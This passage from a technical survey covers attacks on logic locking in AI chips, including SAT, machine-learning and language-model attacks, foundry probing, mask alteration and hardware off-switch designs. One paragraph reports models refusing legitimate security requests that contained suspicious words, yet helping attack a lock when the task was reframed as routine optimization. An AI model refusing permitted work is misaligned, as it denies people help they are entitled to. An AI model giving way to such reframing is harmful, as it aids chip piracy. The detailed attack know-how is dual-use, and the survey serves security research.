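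When the chip itself computes the extra inputs, an attacker can also recover the formulas for them. Saha and colleagues did this in every instance they tested, taking less than four minutes for a Cortex-M0 processor with 400 extra inputs. The attack doesn't reveal the key, so it removes one argument for SCONE's security without fully breaking the scheme. Their suggested repair, which adds an AND operation to each formula, resisted every attack they tried, though they acknowledge that this doesn't prove it secure.

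Dynamic locks try to defeat the SAT attack by changing over time. STREAMLOCK (2026) uses a 128-bit key to generate a keystream, a sequence of random-looking bits, and mixes new bits into the circuit's outputs at every clock cycle. Four researchers, including some of its designers, then tested it in *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking*. They found that the wires just before the outputs carried the correct values, so an attacker with the netlist could read those wires instead of the outputs. Reading them gave the right result for every input tested on three circuits.

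The mixing was moved to wires inside the circuit, but a solver then recovered the key of the largest circuit in 1.3 seconds. The attacker in this test knew the correct values on the masked wires and could therefore calculate the keystream. The 22 masked wires gave 176 bits of keystream over eight clock cycles, more than enough to determine a 128-bit key.

The remedy was to use no more than seven different keystream bits per cycle. The solver then returned wrong keys for up to 10 cycles and reached its 60-second limit at 12. This is weak evidence of security. Ten cycles reveal at most 70 bits, which many keys will fit, and an attacker would need at least 19 cycles to determine all 128. A foundry could also run the solver for months. An attacker who knew which wires were masked could rebuild all three circuits without the key. Repeating the designers' fault analysis would probably identify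 those wires.

Multi-key locks require different keys at different times. In *Cute-Lock* (Lopez and Rezaei, 2025), a counter tracks the clock cycle, and the wrong key for that cycle sends the chip into a wrong state. None of the attacks tested found the correct keys. On the small benchmarks, two of the three attack modes ended without a key or returned a wrong one within two seconds, which suggests that the tools were searching for a single key that works in every cycle, when no such key existed. When Lopez and Rezaei set all the keys to the same value, the attacks succeeded.

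An attacker could instead model the counter and treat the whole sequence as one long key. Lopez and Rezaei note that this approach threatens DK-Lock, an earlier lock with two keys. They also note that SLED, which generates its changing keys from a fixed seed, fails if an attacker solves for the seed, as happened with the scrambled scan chains. Cute-Lock may be harder to attack this way, but their tests don't show whether it is.

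Some recent claims rest on even less evidence. Sahruri and Margala (2025), in *TLGLock*, build key bits into gates that compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold. They report strong resistance because a solver failed to break several circuits in an hour. One of those circuits had a five-bit key, so an attacker could have tried all 32 possibilities. No key in these solver tests was longer than 18 bits.

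*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends reporting the attack time and the numbers of distinguishing inputs and oracle queries, not just key length. According to *LockForge* (2025), most schemes come without a reference implementation, which makes such figures hard to check. A scheme may therefore remain unbroken because no one other than its designers has tested it.

### What "provably secure" has meant

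Papers on logic locking use "provably secure" for several different guarantees. For point-function locks and SFLL, the proofs concern an attacker who sends inputs to a working chip. El Massad and colleagues instead considered an attacker without a working chip, and defined a lock as secure if this attacker can learn nothing about the key from the netlist. Their lock, Meerkat, meets this definition because it is built from a standard representation of the circuit's function, so the netlist contains no traces of an earlier unlocked version. The definition assumes that the foundry considers every possible function equally likely, which is not true of an AI chip, because the foundry knows that the chip contains multipliers.

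Li and colleagues prove a minimum expected number of queries for ObfusLock, which puts key gates on all the inputs of a circuit that almost always gives the same output. If the circuit has m inputs and gives its rarer output for h of the 2^m input patterns, the expected number of queries is at least a constant times 2^m/h. The proof assumes the solver is equally likely to return any valid answer. The guarantee again depends on wrong keys causing few errors. Li and colleagues also rewrite the netlist to hide the lock, but concede that it "seems impossible to exhaust all possible structural analyses".

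| Lock | What the security argument covers | Attackers it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SARLock, Anti-SAT | Queries needed to find an exactly correct key | Those who accept a nearly correct key, or who remove or bypass the lock |
| SFLL | Chance of finding the key within a given number of queries | Those who read the protected pattern from the netlist |
| Meerkat | Secrecy of the key from someone who has only the netlist | Those with a working chip |
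| ObfusLock | Expected number of queries | Those who find the lock by structural analysis |
| AES-based lock | Difficulty of calculating the key from the cipher's output | Those who cut out the cipher or measure the chip's power use |

The proofs also assume the attacker's goal is to find the key. A foundry that wants to sell surplus chips only needs them to work well enough for its customers, and it can change the masks if the lock prevents that.

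## Inferring the key from the design alone

Many attacks on logic locks need an unlocked chip, but a foundry receives the design months before one exists. FALL and KRATT exploit traces that particular locks leave in the netlist, and ordinary key gates leave traces too. If the foundry works out the key at this stage, it can wire the key into its first set of masks and avoid paying for a second.

Sisejkovic, Merchant and colleagues argue in *Deceptive Logic Locking for Hardware Integrity Protection against Machine Learning Attacks* (2021) that many attacks on a working chip are impractical because legitimate vendors never leave the scan chain open.

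Researchers usually score these attacks by the share of key bits they predict correctly, as *LIPSTICK* (2024) notes. Random guessing gets 50 percent on average. A score of 90 percent still leaves about 13 wrong bits in a 128-bit key, and there are about 2 × 10^17 ways to choose which 13.

### How design software gives the key away

Designers rely on resynthesis, a second run of the design software, to blend key gates and their inverters into the surrounding logic. *SAIL* (Chakraborty, Cruz and Bhunia, 2018) measured how well this works by comparing 3,720 key gates and their neighbors before and after resynthesis. Nothing had changed in 36.5 percent of cases, and only the neighbors had changed in another 57.3 percent. The key gate itself had changed in just 6.2 percent.

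The changes were also predictable. Six rules accounted for 41 percent of them and 180 rules for 90 percent, so a machine-learning model can learn to reverse them. The attacker can train the model without the original design by adding more key gates to the locked circuit, using keys they choose, and running the design software. This gives them thousands of examples, each showing a neighborhood before and after resynthesis.

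SAIL uses one model to predict whether the software changed a neighborhood and another to rebuild the earlier version. The attacker then reads the key bit from the rebuilt gates. An XOR gate alone means 0, and an XOR gate followed by an inverter means 1.

SAIL rebuilt 74.5 percent of the neighborhoods exactly. Its better-known figure of 84 percent gives partial credit for neighborhoods with one or two wrong gates. Both figures measure rebuilt neighborhoods rather than recovered key bits, so the 50 percent expected from guessing key bits at random is the wrong comparison. An attacker who assumed that the software had changed nothing would be right 36.5 percent of the time.

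Later attacks skip the rebuilding. SnapShot, introduced in *Challenging the Security of Logic Locking Schemes* (2020), predicts each key bit directly from the gates around it. OMLA does the same with a graph neural network, a model that learns from both items and the connections between them.

### Trying both values of a key bit

Another approach uses design software to compare the two possible values of a key bit. The attacker sets the bit to 0, lets the software simplify the circuit, and records its area, power use and delay, then repeats this with the bit set to 1. The software can usually delete an XOR key gate entirely when the value is correct, while the wrong value leaves an inverter behind. The comparison is only a clue, because an inverter from the original design can cancel the one left by a wrong key bit.

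The SWEEP attack trains on circuits with known keys to interpret these differences. SCOPE needs no such training, and it leaves a key bit undecided if the two results are too similar.

In *Resynthesis-based Attacks Against Logic Locking* (2023), Almeida, Aksoy and colleagues made SCOPE more effective by running it on many versions of the same circuit. They resynthesized each locked circuit with 1,080 combinations of settings, discarded duplicates, and took a vote across the remaining versions for each key bit. The table gives totals for five benchmark circuits, which have 256 key bits combined.

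| Lock | Bits decided | Bits correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKG-Lock | 250 | 250 | 100% |
| Anti-SAT | 256 | 148 | 58% |
| CAS-Lock | 256 | 145 | 57% |
| SFLL | 254 | 140 | 55% |

SKG-Lock, a point-function lock with decoy key bits, failed almost completely. On one circuit, the vote found all 32 key bits in about a day and a half, while the SAT attack had failed on every version of that circuit within its two-day limit. The results for the other three locks are only slightly better than guessing. The Anti-SAT score is also hard to interpret because many different keys unlock the circuit.

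Almeida and colleagues also attacked four larger circuits from a 2019 contest, locked with a combination of random XOR/XNOR key gates and a version of SFLL. In this test they also used a working chip, and they recovered all 308 key bits of the XOR/XNOR gates. They describe the overall accuracy as very high, but only 46 percent of their guesses for the SFLL bits were correct (139 of 302).

Another contest entry, which used no working chip, rejected key values that would make part of the circuit redundant, since designers normally avoid redundant logic. It inferred 174 of the 308 ordinary bits, all correctly. On the SFLL part of one circuit, however, all 51 of its guesses were wrong. Such consistent errors show that the attack had found a real pattern, and flipping the guesses would give the right bits, but an attacker without a working chip couldn't know to do this.

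### Finding the lock instead of the key

*GNNUnlock* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2020) removes the lock without looking for its key. It assumes an attacker inside the foundry who has extracted the netlist from the mask data and knows which locking method the designer used. The attacker locks other circuits with the same method and trains a graph neural network on them to label each gate as part of the lock or part of the original design. The network labels a gate based on its connections and the types of gates within two steps of it.

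Across 564 locked benchmarks, the network labeled at least 99.9 percent of gates correctly on average for each type of lock. Most gates belong to the original design, however, so even a poor classifier can score highly. In Almeida and colleagues' Anti-SAT version of the circuit C7552, the lock added 128 gates to 3,512, so labeling every gate as original would score 96.5 percent. A better measure is whether the attacker can separate the whole lock from the design. GNNUnlock did this for every benchmark after a second program corrected labels that were inconsistent with the wiring. The benchmarks included SFLL-HD settings on which FALL had found no keys.

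### Locks designed to leave no trace

If the circuitry around a key gate doesn't depend on its key bit, a model can't infer the bit from that circuitry. *Challenging the Security of Logic Locking Schemes* recommends that a lock meet this condition before resynthesis, so that the lock's security doesn't depend on what the design software happens to change.

Sisejkovic and colleagues turned this idea into a test. One party repeatedly generates a random circuit, locks it, and sends it to a second party, who guesses the key and learns which bits were right. If the guesser's accuracy rises above 50 percent, the lock leaks information about the key. The test has two versions, one using circuits made only of AND gates and the other using circuits with mixed gates. Ordinary XOR/XNOR locking does badly on the AND-only version, since any inverter there must come from the lock. Passing both versions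 doesn't prove that a lock is secure.

D-MUX, a lock built from multiplexers, corrects a flaw in earlier locks of this kind. In those, the original wire often led only to the multiplexer. If a key bit selected the decoy wire instead, the gates feeding the original wire would serve no purpose, so an attacker could tell that the bit was wrong. D-MUX places its multiplexers so that neither value of a key bit leaves gates unused.

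D-MUX resisted the attacks its designers tried, but a newer attack, MuxLink, targets this kind of lock. *Unraveling Latch Locking Using Machine Learning, Boolean Analysis, and ILP* (2023) cites it among a series of attacks based on graph neural networks. MuxLink learns how gates are connected elsewhere in the circuit and predicts which of a multiplexer's two inputs is the more likely connection. Hiding the key bit in the multiplexer's immediate surroundings doesn't prevent this, because the original design also contains patterns.

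D-MUX is also difficult to use with very large keys, since no multiplexer may create a feedback loop. Reimann, Rezunov and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality*, therefore tested it only with relatively small keys. These were still as long as 3,006 bits in an AES circuit, which is enough for most purposes.

Other defenses add randomness. *DECOR* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a randomized algorithm to weaken the link between a circuit's structure and its key, and reports that this reduced the accuracy of leading attacks to about 50 percent. The lock accepts several correct keys, according to *LockForge*. This hinders a model trained to predict one particular key, but a foundry needs only one working key.

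Lookup tables avoid the problem differently, by withholding part of the logic. *A Security-aware and LUT-based CAD Flow for the Physical Synthesis of eASICs* (2022) reports that SCOPE guessed about half the key bits correctly in a design built this way, which is no better than chance.

### Language models as attackers

General-purpose language models can now do some of this work without special training. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) first tested whether such models could turn a netlist back into the readable code engineers write. The attacker had no working chip, and all names had been removed from the netlist.

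Efe and colleagues' system, LOCA, divides the netlist into groups of related flip-flops, each with all the logic that determines its next values. A separate language-model agent rewrites each group as compact code. A formal checker then either proves that the code matches the gates or returns an example where it doesn't, and the agent can try again. Other agents combine the pieces, with a new proof at each step. The researchers counted a result as a success if it was proven equivalent to the netlist and removed more than 60 percent of its basic logic operators.

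LOCA succeeded at least once on 17 of 21 combinations of model and design, compared with six when the model received the whole netlist at once. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model, the median run cost under a dollar. Rearranging the netlist without changing its function gave little protection, as Haiku still succeeded in 35 of 39 runs on circuits disguised this way.

Key gates prevented LOCA from recovering the original design. In eight runs on circuits with XOR/XNOR locks, the agents produced correct code for the locked circuit, with the key inputs still in it. Efe and colleagues then asked models to guess the keys for three circuits, which had 43, 105 and 882 gates before locking, each with an 8-bit and a 16-bit key.

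GPT-6.1-sol gave the complete correct key in 69 of 120 replies and found the key of every lock at least once. Random guessing would produce about one correct key in 500 replies. The Claude models gave the correct key in 6 of 150 replies. GPT-6.1-sol did almost as well with 16-bit keys (33 of 60 replies) as with 8-bit keys (36 of 60). It also gave the correct key in 27 of 80 replies on unpublished designs, so memory of public circuits can't explain all of its success.

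An attacker without a working chip or the original design can't confirm which guesses are right. Agreement between replies isn't reliable evidence either, since Haiku gave the same wrong key all ten times for one circuit.

Efe and colleagues also tested a lock that adds a state machine and opens only after a secret sequence of four or eight inputs. Haiku identified a working sequence in 52 of 60 replies. A random sequence would have worked at most once in 14 attempts on one circuit and once in 254 on the others. This result is more worrying for overproduction because the foundry can simulate the netlist to check the sequence, then enter it through the chip's ordinary inputs to unlock surplus chips made with the designer's masks. The added-state lock that starts each chip in a different state would be harder to defeat this way, because the foundry would need a new sequence for each chip.

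Language models may also help find weaknesses in new locking methods. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hardware Vulnerability Discovery*, Geist asked several models to analyze the paper that proposed SCONE. Gemini 3.6 reconstructed almost all of the published attack. Gemini 3.1 missed it but proposed a different one. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the answers and judged Gemini 3.1's attack valid, but its judgment is weaker evidence than a demonstration on a locked circuit.

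Safety training may not stop a foundry employee from using a language model to attack a lock. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) describes tests in which models refused legitimate security requests that contained suspicious words, but helped attack a lock when the user presented the task as routine circuit optimization.

### Language models as lock designers

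Locks designed by language models have so far been weak. Ghimire, Mirfasihi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Secure Hardware?*, built a system in which a model chooses where to put the key gates, ordinary software inserts them, and the model revises its plan after seeing test results. In 72 runs with keys of 8, 16 and 32 bits, every circuit worked with the correct key, but the SAT attack recovered that key every time, after an average of eight to ten distinguishing inputs. Wrong keys corrupted only about 5 percent of outputs on average. The models included GPT-5 and two small open ones. Current models might choose better positions, but the system mostly offered lock types already known to be vulnerable.

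Language models have been more useful for reproducing published locks. *LockForge* used them to turn papers on ten locking methods into working code. All ten implementations passed their tests with GPT-5, but only two did with DeepSeek-V3. Having the code makes it easier for independent researchers to test a lock and for attackers to generate training examples.

### From small circuits to an AI chip

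*Bad Benchmarks and a Fourier-Analytic Framework* (Chhotaray, Labowski and Shrimpton, 2026) reports that nearly all practical schemes for hiding a design have been broken, and that the claims made for them rested mainly on old, small benchmark circuits. Likewise, an attack that succeeds on small circuits may not succeed on a chip with billions of transistors.

A chip's size offers little protection against attacks that examine only the gates around each key gate. SAIL examines at most ten gates at a time, so the computation it needs depends on the number of key gates, not the size of the chip. When the key length was tripled, its share of exact reconstructions stayed at about 75 percent. It did best on c6288, the multiplier that is so hard for SAT solvers, because the circuit repeats the same structure many times. AI chips contain huge numbers of multipliers, so they may be unusually vulnerable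 to this attack.

Resynthesis is harder to scale. Producing all the versions of a circuit with a few thousand gates took between 13 hours and four days. Working only on the part of the circuit that contained an SFLL lock reduced this to between six and eight hours. A foundry has months to run the attack, but a designer who spread key gates across many large blocks would make it take much longer.

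The language-model results are the hardest to extrapolate. The largest circuit from which LOCA recovered code had 20,794 gates, and a chip with 80 billion transistors is about a million times larger. Longer keys are also harder to guess in full. GPT-6.1-sol found 55 percent of the 16-bit keys, which would correspond to about 96 percent accuracy per bit if its errors were independent. At that accuracy, it would get a 128-bit key right less than once in 100 replies. But a typical reply would contain about five wrong bits, which is few enough that an attacker with a working chip could correct them.

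A foundry may also be able to check its guesses at the key before it has a working chip, using the same test data as Plaza and Markov's attack. Akib, Liu and Srivastava (2025) show in *Knowledge Is Power* that a foundry with background knowledge of a design can also unlock it without a working system. For example, if the foundry recognizes a locked block in an AI chip as a multiplier, it can simulate the block with a guessed key and see whether it multiplies correctly.

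## What a foundry can do with probes and altered masks

The attacks described so far use the netlist, test data or the outputs of a working chip. A foundry can also measure the signals inside a chip, or alter the masks before it prints more copies. *A critical view on the real-world security of logic locking* (Engels, Hoffmann and Paar, 2022) argues that research on logic locking has neglected both possibilities, and that together they defeat almost every proposed scheme.

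### The foundry as a realistic attacker

Most papers on logic locking name the foundry as the attacker but assume it can do little more than choose a chip's inputs and observe its outputs. Liu and colleagues, for example, rule out probing because shields can protect the circuit. El Massad and colleagues assume that read-proof memory prevents the foundry from reading the key.

Engels and colleagues consider these limits unrealistic. A foundry owns probing equipment so its engineers can find out why chips fail. It can alter masks because new masks often have defects that need repair. It also has the layout, so it knows what each part of the chip is.

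They propose judging a lock by three goals that a foundry might have:

- **Unlock chips as made.** The foundry keeps using the designer's masks and finds a way to unlock the surplus. This is the cheapest form of overproduction.
- **Weaken the lock during manufacture.** The foundry alters the masks so that it can unlock every chip it prints from then on.
- **Obtain an unlocked netlist.** This is enough to steal the design, but making chips from it requires a new set of masks.

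Papers often report that an attack succeeded without saying which goal it achieved. Subramanyan and colleagues, for instance, counted a lock as broken once they had its internal key, even though against EPIC that key gives the foundry only an unlocked netlist.

### Reading the key from a working chip

A locked circuit's key gates need their key bits for as long as the chip runs, so the circuit can't fetch its key from protected memory, use it briefly and erase the copy, as an ordinary cryptographic circuit can. Engels and colleagues conclude that a locked chip always has its internal key in flip-flops during operation, however secure the memory it came from. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) points out that this makes the attack easier, because the attacker doesn't need to control the chip's clock to catch the key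 at the right moment.

Rahman, Tajik and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a real chip in *The Key is Left under the Mat*. They used optical probing, which shines a laser through the back of the chip and measures the reflected light. This works because silicon is transparent to infrared light and the reflection changes with the transistors' electrical activity.

The laser attack targeted a 28-nanometer FPGA chip configured to behave as a locked circuit. It recovered an 8-bit key from a small test circuit and a 32-bit key from a benchmark circuit with 596 gates. It doesn't require the chip's layout, though a foundry would have it. The laser worked through the full thickness of the silicon, about 700 micrometers, so the attack required no thinning or polishing.

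The equipment rents for about $300 an hour, including an operator. Rahman and colleagues estimate that an attacker without the layout would need no more than eight working days and less than $20,000. Because scanning time grows only in proportion to key length, a longer key does little to stop an attacker who can read the bits, even though it makes guessing infeasible.

Researchers have used similar tools to read other kinds of data from chips. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) describes experiments that extracted the contents of flip-flops in a 60-nanometer FPGA and a key from a microcontroller's memory. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* mentions that researchers have read 14-nanometer memory. But FPGAs and memories are easier to interpret than the logic of most chips because their structures are more regular. None of these experiments read the key of a chip manufactured with a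 lock in its own gates.

### Making every chip the same

A foundry that reads a shared internal key can unlock its whole surplus, unless the chips require separate activation codes. Engels and colleagues point out that these codes depend on a source of randomness, such as a PUF, and that altered masks can replace its output with a constant. The lock then receives the same value on every chip made from those masks, so one activation code works for all of them. The foundry can change only the value sent to the lock, so that other circuits using the random source, including self-tests, still work normally.

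If the designer sends EPIC's activation codes to the foundry, the foundry can request a code for one altered chip and use it on all the others. It doesn't need to probe a chip or break any cryptography, and the designer logs only one activation. Engels and colleagues suggest that the foundry would finish the genuine order before altering the masks, so the designer would never receive an altered chip. The designer could make this harder by refusing requests after the order is complete, unless the foundry already had the code it needed.

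The attack fails if the designer activates every chip on its own premises, because the foundry receives no codes. The foundry would have to buy an activated chip and read the internal key from it. With altered masks, it could then build the key into its surplus chips or make them accept activation codes without a valid signature.

The same reasoning probably applies to Alkabani and Koushanfar's scheme, in which a PUF starts each chip in a different state. If altered masks made every chip start in the same state, one sequence of inputs would unlock them all.

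Engels and colleagues found only one scheme, CLIP, that gives each chip its own internal key. CLIP derives the key from sensors that measure small differences between transistors, so reading one chip's key doesn't help with the next. But a foundry can alter the masks to force the sensors' output, which lets it choose the key. CLIP also has a simpler weakness, because the chip's designer has to test each chip to learn its key, and CLIP's inventors acknowledge that an attacker could run the same tests.

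The table summarizes what Engels and colleagues' analysis implies for each type of lock.

| Lock and activation method | Probing alone | Altered masks alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared internal key, loaded directly | Unlocks chips as made; gives unlocked netlist | No random value to fix | Not needed |
| CLIP | Reveals the key of the probed chip only | Unlocks altered chips; gives unlocked netlist | Not needed |
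| EPIC, codes sent to the foundry | Gives unlocked netlist | Unlocks altered chips | Unlocks altered chips; gives unlocked netlist |
| EPIC, chips activated by the designer | Gives unlocked netlist | No gain | Unlocks altered chips; gives unlocked netlist |

Neither attack unlocks EPIC chips made with the designer's unchanged masks. EPIC therefore still prevents overproduction in the strict sense and forces a dishonest foundry to alter the design. Engels and colleagues call its activation protocol a strength for this reason, though they conclude that no existing scheme is secure against a determined foundry.

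Probing also weakens the case for cipher-based locks. The AES-based lock resisted overproduction because the SAT attack didn't reveal the cipher's input key, but an attacker with a probe could try to read that key directly. If the chip accepts the key without a signature, the foundry could then unlock its surplus chips without making new masks.

### What has been argued and what has been shown

Engels and colleagues describe their evaluation as theoretical. They did not probe a locked chip or alter a mask themselves, but relied on published evidence that the tools to do so exist.

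Perez and Pagliarini (2021) give the closest demonstration of the manufacturing attack in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*. Acting as a rogue element inside a foundry, they added a hidden circuit to each of four cryptographic cores in a finished layout, then had the chip made in a 65-nanometer process. In every sample they tested, the hidden circuits leaked the cores' secret keys through the chip's power use. Perez and Pagliarini estimate that the whole attack takes little more than an hour.

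They changed the layout files rather than an existing mask, and they targeted a cryptographic key rather than a lock. But Engels and colleagues' attack only requires holding a signal constant, which is easier than adding a circuit. A similar hidden circuit might also make an activated chip leak its internal key, letting the foundry get the key without a probe.

Engels and colleagues concede that locking still stops most attackers, including a single rogue employee. It also protects a chip that isn't on sale, such as a military design, if an outsider steals its files, because the thief has no chip to probe. This protection depends on an honest foundry. Military customers often order all their chips in one batch, which leaves a dishonest foundry free to alter the masks afterward.

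### Probing the newest chips

*Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* replied to both critiques in 2020, before Engels and colleagues published their final version. It argues that probing exploits the technology used to build the lock, not a flaw in locking itself, and that designers should combine locks with separate protection against tampering. But logic locking requires the key to be present all the time, so exposure to probing is part of the method. The paper's argument better fits a lock that needs its key only briefly.

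The reply's technical objection is stronger. The smallest detail an optical probe can distinguish is about

R = 0.61 × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures the range of angles over which the lens collects light. For a laser with a wavelength of 1,064 nanometers and a numerical aperture of 3, R is about 216 nanometers. Neighboring transistor gates in current AI chips are only about 50 nanometers apart, so one reading would mix the signals of several. The paper considers it very difficult to see individual gates at 7 nanometers and below. It adds that the foundry would have to find the key gates first, and that designers can hide them in densely packed logic.

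Electron beams can resolve much finer detail than optical methods. *Electron beam probing of active advanced FinFET circuit with fin level resolution* (2018) reports probing fully working 10- and 14-nanometer chips at a resolution finer than a single fin, the thin ridge of silicon that forms part of a transistor. *High Spatial and Energy Resolution Fault Isolation by Electron Beam Probing* (2020) describes an Intel tool that can image logic states far more sharply than optical methods. The engineers were looking for faults, but the same techniques might also reveal key bits, since those are logic states too.

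Newer chip structures obstruct both kinds of probe. In gate-all-around transistors, the metal gate surrounds the channel and blocks light from reaching it, although ASM International, a professional society for materials engineers, expects that some laser methods could still work. Backside power delivery is a bigger obstacle because it moves the chip's power lines to the back, the side used for optical probing. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers*, Intel already uses it in its 18A process, and Samsung and TSMC planned to introduce it in their SF2 and A16 processes.

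*Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026) says that the main laser and light-emission techniques will no longer work on chips with backside power. Electron beams need a clear line of sight, but most high-performance chips have more than ten layers of wiring on the front, and much of the wiring engineers want to reach is at the bottom. They have to cut access holes through the layers above it.

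However, a foundry must still be able to see inside its chips to find faults and improve its yield. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025) describes new probing methods that Intel developed for this purpose. *Die Level Fault Isolation* (Ke, Tsai and Lin, 2025) presents work by TSMC and the equipment maker Thermo Fisher on electron-beam probing of an A16 device.

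Reading a key is harder than finding a fault in one respect, because test results tell engineers roughly where to look for a fault and a few signals may be enough, while a 128-bit key requires 128 correct readings. Reading a key on the newest chips could take a long time and ruin many samples. But if all the chips share an internal key, the foundry has to succeed only once, and it could use a SAT solver to find any bits it failed to read. Most AI chips now in use also come from processes without backside power.

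Engineers can also edit a finished chip with a focused ion beam, which cuts connections or adds new ones. Rahman and colleagues note that a chip could hinder their attack by counting restarts and erasing its key after too many, but that a foundry might use the beam to remove the counter. ASM International expects power lines on the back of the chip to be the greatest challenge yet for circuit editing. Thermo Fisher Scientific advertises an editing system for chips with these power lines and gate-all-around transistors. Producing a surplus by editing chips one at a time would be slow, but editing a single chip could be enough to obtain a key that all the chips share.

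### Altering the newest masks

Engels and colleagues' evidence on masks is rather old. They cite a 2006 study that found repairing a mask much cheaper than writing a new one. They also cite a repaired mask from the 32-nanometer generation and a 2012 statement by the toolmaker Zeiss that its equipment could work well below 20 nanometers. Manufacturers now print the finest layers of AI chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. EUV masks are harder to make and repair because they reflect light from a stack of very thin layers, with the chip's pattern in an absorbing material on top.

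Repair tools have improved along with the masks. An electron-beam tool introduced in 2021 has removed a flaw 9 nanometers wide from an EUV mask. The pattern on the mask is four times larger than on the wafer, so this corresponds to about 2 nanometers on the wafer. *Advanced absorber and compensation repair for EUV reticles* (Rodriguez, Chegwidden and colleagues, 2024) reports successful use of another kind of repair in high-volume manufacturing. When a defect lies inside the reflective stack, engineers trim the absorber around it so that more light reflects and the pattern prints correctly.

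When repairing a mask defect, engineers have usually worked out how much to trim by trial and error. In *EUV multilayer defect repair for advanced masks using rigorous aerial image-based modeling* (2026), Yoo, Dawes and colleagues at Synopsys and Intel calculated the amount in advance with a computer model. They tested the method on real defects measuring 21 to 23 nanometers and report that many more repairs now succeed at the first attempt.

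These results show that even modern masks can be altered, but not that a foundry could easily disable a lock this way. A repair restores a pattern that engineers already know will work, while an attacker would have to create a new one that prints reliably and makes the right connection. Engels and colleagues expect the change to be simple because power lines run close to the gates, but backside power delivery moves those lines. Rodriguez and colleagues add that the next generation of EUV masks will require even more precise edges.

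For a valuable chip, the foundry may be able to replace the old masks instead of repairing them. Suppose replacing the masks for the affected layers costs $10 million and each surplus AI chip sells for $25,000. The first 400 chips would pay for the masks, excluding production costs. Large foundries also have their own mask plants. Silicon Semiconductor reported TSMC's purchase of a Zeiss repair tool for its mask plant in Hsinchu as far back as the 65-nanometer generation. So a foundry that makes AI chips could probably produce altered masks without an outside supplier.

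### Shields, split manufacturing and inspection

Designers can make probing harder with active shields, which detect interference with the wires covering a circuit, or with sensors that detect polishing on the back of the chip. Engels and colleagues accept that these measures make an attack more difficult but say the underlying weakness remains. Rahman and colleagues' experiment required no polishing, so a polishing sensor would not have detected it.

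*Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* suggests making chips on heavily doped silicon, whose added impurities absorb infrared light. This could work against a customer with a laser, but it is a weak defense against the foundry, which could print a few chips on ordinary wafers and have one activated. The foundry also makes any shield or sensor, so it can leave them out of the chips it intends to probe.

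A protection built into the logic would be harder for a foundry to leave out. Rahman, Dipu and colleagues (2021) designed gates that hide the activity of nearby logic from optical probes, and report high resistance to such probing in *CONCEALING-Gate*. This doesn't show that the gates would also resist an electron beam.

Split manufacturing withholds part of the design from the foundry. One factory makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and a second factory, which the designer trusts, adds the rest. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* lists this as a defense against piracy by the foundry, but not by test facilities or customers. Extra wafers from the first factory would be useless without the missing wires. But the designer needs a trusted factory that can add wiring to another company's advanced wafers, and few factories could do this for an AI chip. The first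 factory may also be able to guess some of the missing connections from where its own wires end.

Inspection is the main way to detect altered masks. A laboratory can strip a chip layer by layer and compare electron-microscope images with the layout, but this destroys the chip, so a designer can examine only a sample. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) describes how a foundry or a rogue engineer can alter logic cells in ways that are hard to discover after manufacture. *Trojan Awakener* proposes a laser method for finding dormant malicious circuits while the chip is running. The method relies on the same kind of imaging that can expose keys, so backside power would obstruct both inspectors and attackers.

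Even a perfect inspection of delivered chips would miss the attack if the foundry altered the masks after completing the order. To detect it, the designer would have to examine a surplus chip or the masks. Since the designer pays for the masks, it could demand that the foundry destroy them under supervision after the last wafer. The foundry could then no longer alter those masks, but it would still have the files it needs to make new ones.

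## Activation and licensing designs proposed for AI chips

Most proposals for controlling AI chips add circuits that stop a chip from working unless an authorizer has recently signed a usage license. The authorizer could be the designer, a regulator or several governments acting together. These designs do not hide the chip's function, and they have no secret internal key, shared by every chip of the design, that a foundry could read or wire into new masks.

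EPIC also checks a signature, but only once, to deliver the internal key, and the activated chip then works permanently. A chip with a usage license needs a new one each time the license expires. As Petrie, Aarne and colleagues point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the owner controls what information reaches a chip and could block any command to switch it off. A reliable off-switch must therefore disable the chip whenever a new license fails to arrive.

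*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies logic locking to AI accelerators to protect a generative model's weights from customers and cloud companies. It scrambles part of the model so that the model works properly only on an accelerator that holds the right key. The scheme does not limit how many accelerators a foundry can make.

### The embedded off-switch

The most detailed hardware design is in James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), published that September. Petrie spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a piece of logic that the chip can't do without, such as an adder or a switch that routes data, and works as follows:

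1. When the chip powers up, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the logic it controls doesn't run.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce. The chip sends this out, probably through its owner, to the authorizer.
3. The authorizer uses its private key to sign a license for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with the authorizer's public key. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
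5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the logic stops until a new license arrives.

The nonce prevents an owner from using the same license twice. If a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, ran for five years and every block received two licenses a day, the authorizer would sign about 3.65 × 10^13 licenses. The chance that a new nonce matched any earlier one would be about 10^−25.

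Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. Compact versions need fewer than 9,000 gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. For a chip with 10,000 blocks, the total is

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would add about 0.5 percent.

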